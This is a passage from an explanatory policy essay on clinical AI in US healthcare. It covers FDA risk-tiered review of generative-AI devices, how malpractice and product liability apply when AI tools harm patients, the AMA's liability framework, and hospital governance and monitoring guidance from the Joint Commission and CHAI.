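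The obvious compromise is to review riskier tools more strictly, and the agency has started to consider how. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, asking about risk assessment, testing before sale and monitoring afterward. The paper suggests judging a device by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. A program that explains test results to patients would rank low, and one that places clinical orders by itself would rank high. The Chamber supports the approach in principle. Parent could presumably accept it too, since he wanted the field only to slow down a little. But it is still only a discussion paper, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice.

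### Who is liable when a tool injures a patient

Parent does not appear to have proposed a liability rule anywhere, but existing US law already gives an injured patient several people to sue.

A patient who sues a clinician for malpractice must show that the clinician fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent colleague would have done, and that this caused the injury. A doctor who follows a bad AI recommendation is not automatically negligent, since a competent colleague might have followed it too. The standard may change as AI spreads. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that it could come to include the use of AI, in which case a doctor might be negligent for ignoring a good tool.

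A hospital is usually responsible for its employees' negligence. It can also be negligent itself, for example by choosing a tool carelessly or failing to maintain it. A patient can sue the developer under product liability law over a defective design or an inadequate warning, but courts have disagreed about whether software by itself is a "product". Federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices that went through full premarket approval. It gives much less protection to devices that the FDA cleared as substantially equivalent to older ones, which is how most AI devices reach the market.

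These claims can overlap. Peter Kolbert, who handles claims for a medical insurance business, compared AI to a surgical scope that malfunctions during an operation. He told InformationWeek that the physician may be responsible, but that the physician and the patient will probably both sue the manufacturer.

The article also quoted two doctors who disagreed about who should bear most of the responsibility. Ehrenfeld argued that it belongs to whoever can best reduce the risk, which means those who designed, developed or deployed the tool and often not the doctor using it. He said doctors would refuse to adopt AI if they carried too much of the liability. Jeffrey Ferranti, the chief digital officer of Duke Health, thought doctors should be responsible for whatever they put in a chart and every treatment decision they make, with or without AI. He said a doctor who uses bad information from AI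 is responsible for the result, just as if it had come from Google.

Ehrenfeld's principle is the better one for allocating costs, but it does not always favor doctors. Take the deterioration alert again:

- If it misses patients because the vendor trained it on a very different population and did not say so, the vendor was best placed to prevent the injury.
- If it misses them because a manager raised the threshold to spare tired nurses, the hospital was.
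- If it goes off correctly and a nurse ignores it for no good reason, the nurse was.

Ferranti's comparison works when a doctor has a recommendation to read and time to check it, but it is much less convincing when an alert never went off, because the doctor has nothing to check. It also offers little guidance on software that acts alone. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions autonomously. Goodman and Morgan compare the human supervision of such systems to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student turns up at the office. If the system fails to detect that it needs human help, no doctor has made the treatment decision for which Ferranti would hold a doctor responsible.

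The AMA has since developed Ehrenfeld's position into a framework. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the framework gives physicians, developers and health care organizations separate responsibilities, on the grounds that doctors do not control much of how a tool is built and deployed. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that it also targets the indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts. These clauses can require a customer, such as a hospital, to pay the cost of a lawsuit even if a court finds the developer at fault.

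Other doctors' and hospitals' groups went further in their comments on the FDA's discussion paper, asking the agency to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices (Vaidya, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, 2026). By November doctors were seeking a liability shield for AI's mistakes, according to Bettelheim's *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (2026). All these groups have an obvious interest in the outcome. A shield would be reasonable for errors that a careful doctor could not have caught, though malpractice law should already excuse many of those. A broader shield would give doctors less reason to check the output, and could leave an injured patient with nobody to sue if the developer also had a defense.

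### Which institutions should be accountable

Lawsuits come after an injury, so someone has to look for failures earlier. The Cures Act exemption leaves much of this work to individual clinicians, who are supposed to review the basis for each recommendation. Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, calls clinicians an imperfect source of governance, and the evidence he collects on how medical AI fails helps explain why.

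Doctors can't see much of what goes wrong with clinical AI. Price notes that sepsis models became much less accurate when the coronavirus pandemic changed hospitals' mix of patients in 2020. A hospital could measure such a decline by comparing thousands of predictions with outcomes, but a doctor who sees a few septic patients a month could hardly do so. Doctors also lack basic facts about the tools. In a study of 903 AI devices that Price cites, fewer than a third had separate performance results reported for each sex, and fewer than a quarter had them for different ages. A doctor with an 85-year-old patient may therefore have no way to find out whether the software works for people that old.

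Hospitals are also better placed to fix the way people use a tool, since a single nurse cannot redesign a ward's routine around a new alert. Price writes that most of the AI device problems reported to the FDA were technical, but that those involving human use or workflow were four times as likely to harm patients.

The main attempt to give hospitals this job is guidance issued in September 2025 by the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. It recommends that hospitals set up a formal structure for governing AI, check tools for risk and bias, monitor them after deployment, train staff, and report safety problems confidentially so that other hospitals can learn from them. The reporting would address one of Price's main complaints, that a hospital has no obvious way to tell others about a fault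 it discovers. The guidance is voluntary, but hospitals listen to the Joint Commission because they depend on accreditation.

Cost is the main difficulty. A large academic hospital may already employ data scientists who can test a model on local records, while a small rural hospital may have only a few IT staff, none free to do this. The small hospital probably needs the testing more. Developers tend to train AI on data from large academic centers, Price explains, and it typically performs worse on patients unlike those in its training data. If accreditors made the guidance compulsory without paying for the work, some small hospitals would have to give up useful tools or fill in the forms without doing the tests.

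Small hospitals could share a monitoring service, perhaps run by a nearby university or a state hospital association, and vendors could pay for local testing as a condition of sale. Developers should still disclose how they trained and validated their models, since they already have this information and each hospital would otherwise have to work it out separately. The federal disclosure rule for health records was meant to provide some of this information, so repealing it would most hurt the hospitals that can least afford to test the software themselves.
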